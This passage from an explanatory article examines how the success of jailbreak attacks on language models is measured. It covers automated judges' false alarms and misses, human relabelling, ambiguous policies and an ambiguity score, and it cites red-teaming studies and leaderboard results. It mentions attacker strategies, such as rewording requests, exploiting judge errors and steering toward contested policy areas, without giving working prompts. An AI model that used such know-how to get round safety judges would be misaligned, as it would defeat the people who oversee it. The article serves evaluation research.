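| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | over 99.9% |

Real errors are not independent, and this can make the inflation smaller or larger. If the judge errs on only one request in ten, and flags 10% of the harmless replies to those requests, its overall error rate is still 1%. The attack success rate then levels off at 10%, however many tries the tester makes. But an attack that uses the judge's verdicts to choose its next try may find the judge's mistakes faster than random tries would.

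Judges also miss forbidden replies. For a single try per request, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected score as

$$t\alpha+u(1-\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the true success rate, $t$ is the share of forbidden replies that the judge flags and $u$ is the share of harmless replies that it flags. In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's replies. Yet one model gets a score of 60% and the other 46%. This happens if the judge has a $t$ of 90% and a $u$ of 30% on the first model's replies, but 76% and 16% on the second's. A judge's overall accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

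False alarms matter more as models improve. Suppose a judge catches 80% of forbidden replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If a tenth of a model's replies are forbidden, about 90% of the flagged replies are real failures. If only one in a thousand is forbidden, that share falls to 7%. Similarly, attacks on stronger image networks more often produce images that people would also label differently.

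*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how often a flag is right in practice. The researchers attacked four models with 100 kinds of harmful request and used an automated judge to pick out replies that looked harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of the flagged replies and found only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless replies the wrong way round, but its counts are clear.)

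Four other automated judges then classified a balanced selection of these replies, and on average they did little better than chance. This understates their accuracy in ordinary use. One judge had already flagged every reply in the selection as harmful, so the plain refusals that are easiest to classify were mostly missing. But the flagged replies determine an attack's success rate, because only they can raise the maximum. When the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged replies that were really harmful, the attack with the highest rate in one comparison dropped to the lowest.

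### When people check the judge

The people who check an automated judge also make mistakes. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared such a judge with human labels on 600 replies. The authors' organisation, FAR.AI, uses the leaderboard to rank models by their resistance to requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. The judge scores how fully a reply complies, how relevant it is and how much of a checklist of harmful content it contains. It counts an attack as successful only if all three scores pass a threshold.

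The judge's verdict differed from the first human label on 84 replies. Reviewers labelled these replies again without seeing either, and changed 18 of the human labels. They changed 16 from successful to failed attacks and two from failed to successful.

| | First labels | After the second look |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agrees with people | 86.0% | 89.0% |
| Failed attacks that the judge flags | 2.9% | 2.3% |
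| Successful attacks that the judge misses | 28.5% | 23.6% |

According to the second review, more than a fifth of the judge's apparent errors were therefore human errors. However, the reviewers didn't re-examine the 516 replies on which the judge and the first label agreed, so any mistakes common to both remain. Checking only the disagreements can raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

Two people also independently labelled a fifth of the sample. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.80 (1 is perfect), which corresponds to the same label on roughly 90% of replies. The judge's initial 86% is a little below that.

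A few wrong labels matter most for a model that rarely fails. The first labellers marked five of 100 replies from GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, as successful attacks, but all five were rejected on a second look. The judge had wrongly flagged two other replies. With a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, a tester who made 100 independent tries at each request and counted any flag as a success would report a success 90% of the time, even if the model never failed.

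The leaderboard avoids this by counting an attack only if it works on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one area, such as biology. Scattered false alarms are very unlikely to reach that threshold, but missed successes can keep a real attack below it. If the judge misses 23.6% of successes at random, an attack that worked on every request would fall short about a third of the time. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their count of working attacks may be too low.

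### Policies that people read differently

Rereading a case helps when the reader has made a mistake, but not when the policy doesn't settle the case. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of case to test whether two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, resist attacks better when they reason for longer before replying.

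In the clearly defined tasks, anyone could check whether an attack had succeeded. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while the attacker tried to make it answer "42". In another, the attacker tried to make the model output a particular word while reading a website, and human and automated graders agreed every time. In most of these tasks, the attacker's success rate approached zero as the models reasoned for longer.

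The results were different for requests for help with wrongdoing, where even human evaluators often disagreed about whether a reply broke the policy. On one set of reworded requests, the attack success rate reached 25%, and longer reasoning didn't seem to help. The researchers read the flagged replies and found many hard to classify. For example, the automated grader had flagged a general account of how people have plagiarised academic work, but the researchers saw nothing illegal in it.

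In another test, an automated attacker rewrote each request, and the grader compared the model's reply with the original request. Some rewritten requests no longer asked for anything the policy forbade, so a model that followed the policy perfectly would have answered them. The grader judged such answers by the original request's label, and robust error has the same flaw when a perturbation changes the correct label.

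Zaremba and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement in this test to the mismatch between grader and policy, not to a lack of robustness. This is plausible, but they support it with examples, not a count of unfair failures. OpenAI also has an interest in this explanation because the models are its own. In a separate test with 40 human attackers, experts judged the results against real policies. Those results suggest that longer reasoning helps somewhat. The attackers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three levels in between.

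Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, that longer reasoning made models less robust if the attacker could see the reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that longer reasoning improves robustness more in models that are already robust.

The requests themselves can also be ambiguous. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that an earlier study had written to violate the policies of large AI companies. Models had complied with 31% to 52% of them without any attack, but this rate may overstate how unsafe the models were, because some of the requests did not clearly violate the policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the policies forbids. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's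 policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable.

### Measuring how ambiguous a policy is

Testers need a measure of ambiguity to tell how much of a success rate comes from unclear rules. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) proposed one in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. They ask people to apply a policy to particular cases and measure how much the verdicts differ, rather than asking whether the policy sounds vague.

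Each rater says whether the policy permits a case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. These two answers give a verdict $x_k$ for rater $k$, which is 1 for "permitted", 0 for "prohibited" and 0.5 if the answers don't fit together. With $\bar{x}$ as the average verdict, the case's ambiguity score is

$$4\bar{x}(1-\bar{x})=\underbrace{\frac{4}{\ell}\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}x_k(1-x_k)}_{\text{within raters}}+\underbrace{4s^2}_{\text{between raters}},$$

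where $\ell$ is the number of raters and $s^2$ is the variance of their verdicts. The policy's score is the average over all cases.

A case scores 0 if all the raters give the same definite verdict, and 0.64 if eight of ten say "permitted" and two say "prohibited". It scores 1 if the raters split evenly between definite verdicts, or if none of them can tell what the policy implies. Shared uncertainty contributes only to the formula's first term and an even split only to the second, so the terms distinguish these two situations.

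The ambiguity score depends heavily on the choice of cases. If the policy is our rule for calling an input on the line a cat, its ambiguity is 0.13 when the cases come from the whole line and 0.67 when they all come from the contested part between 4 and 6. Dong and colleagues therefore compare policies only using the same cases and raters. Jailbreak tests should include the kinds of request that attackers end up making, since attackers may steer towards the parts of a policy that people interpret differently.

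Asking enough people is expensive, so Dong and colleagues also tried simulating raters with a language model. They compared the results with the judgements of US adults on 20 possible university speech policies, with 30 people applying each policy to 20 real controversies. The simulated and human rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.48, which is useful but far from good enough to replace people. Directly asking a language model how ambiguous each policy was worked much worse. On another set of policies, designed so that how clear a policy sounded didn't match how much raters disagreed about it, these direct ratings put the policies in almost the reverse of the correct order.

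The problem with university speech rules seems to apply to AI policies too. Dong and colleagues cite work by Clifford and colleagues in which different interpreters of the same written principles for AI agreed only 73% of the time.

### Better ways to score replies

The easiest improvement is to have a second judge check every flagged reply. If each judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and their errors are independent, both flag only one harmless reply in 10,000. The false success rate after 100 tries then falls from 63% to 1%. But requiring both judges to flag a reply also misses more real failures. If each judge independently misses 24% of them, the pair misses 42%.

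Automated judges also tend to make the same mistakes as one another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which its judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong, so a blind second reading by a person is more useful than another automated verdict. Rando and colleagues also warn that a defence that filters replies with a model similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score without stopping the failures that both the filter and the judge miss.

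*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies per request before reporting a success. If 22% of flagged replies are really harmful and the errors are independent, there is a 71% chance that at least one of five is harmful. However, the 22% is an average over four models that sometimes fail. For a model that never fails, all five would be false alarms, so somebody still has to read the flagged replies.

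Testers can also grade harm on a scale instead of recording only a yes or no. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* used five levels, from outright refusal to full compliance, and counted everything from level 3 upwards as harmful. Level 3 includes incomplete answers with many warnings, which a reader with a narrower definition of harm might accept. If testers publish how many replies fall at each level, readers can apply their own cut-off. This scale measures the model's willingness to help more than danger, since instructions that wouldn't work can still reach level 5.

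Grades also make it possible to average the scores of the worst few replies instead of using only the worst one. In one test, Zaremba and colleagues tried 35 attacks on each request and averaged the scores of the worst 10% of replies, or three or four per request. A single judging error can still affect this average, but can't decide the result alone.

Testers can also report clear and disputed cases separately. *A Coin Flip for Safety* offers a set of the 41 kinds of request that automated judges classify most accurately, and a second set of replies that most judges get wrong. The judges averaged 70% accuracy on the first set and 57% overall (a caption in the paper says 53%). Part of that gain is probably luck, because the researchers chose the 41 using the same labels they used to measure accuracy. The method also finds requests that are easy for machines to judge, which may not be the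 ones people agree about.

Testers can find out where people disagree by letting raters choose more than one answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that a rater who finds both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable normally has to pick one, so a model judging the same comment appears to be wrong if it picks the other. They suggest adding a "maybe" option or letting raters select every reasonable answer. When they compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, the usual method chose a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their method chose.

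Such answers would let testers publish separate rates for clear and disputed failures. If a model clearly fails on 2% of requests and arguably fails on another 15%, its developer mainly needs to clarify the policy. If the figures were reversed, the developer would need better defences. A single failure rate of 17% would not distinguish these cases.

### Severe harms are less often disputed

Rando and colleagues describe the view that preventing jailbreaks may be easier than making image classifiers robust, because a model should never give instructions for explosives in any context. A tester who scores only replies this clearly harmful can ignore most borderline cases, much as the birds-and-bicycles contest did by requiring unanimous judges. Rando and colleagues reply that dangerous knowledge can take many forms, so a requirement that a model never provide it is still hard to define and test.

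The leaderboard gives this view some support. Timm and colleagues wrote 180 technical requests that were meant to be harmful whatever reason the user gave, and two experts rated each one. The experts largely agreed about biology, radiological and nuclear threats, and cyberattacks. They agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where the materials and procedures also have industrial or educational uses. The automated judge also raised false alarms most often in chemistry, at 7.6% compared with less than 3% in every other area, although the 7.6% comes from only five replies.

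Even so, a few disputed replies can't explain the differences between models. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and found 63 that met the 75% bar against Grok 4.5, but none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack success rate can therefore be a good way to compare models on the most dangerous requests. It is much less reliable for rules about political activities or adult content, where people may disagree about whether the model should have refused.
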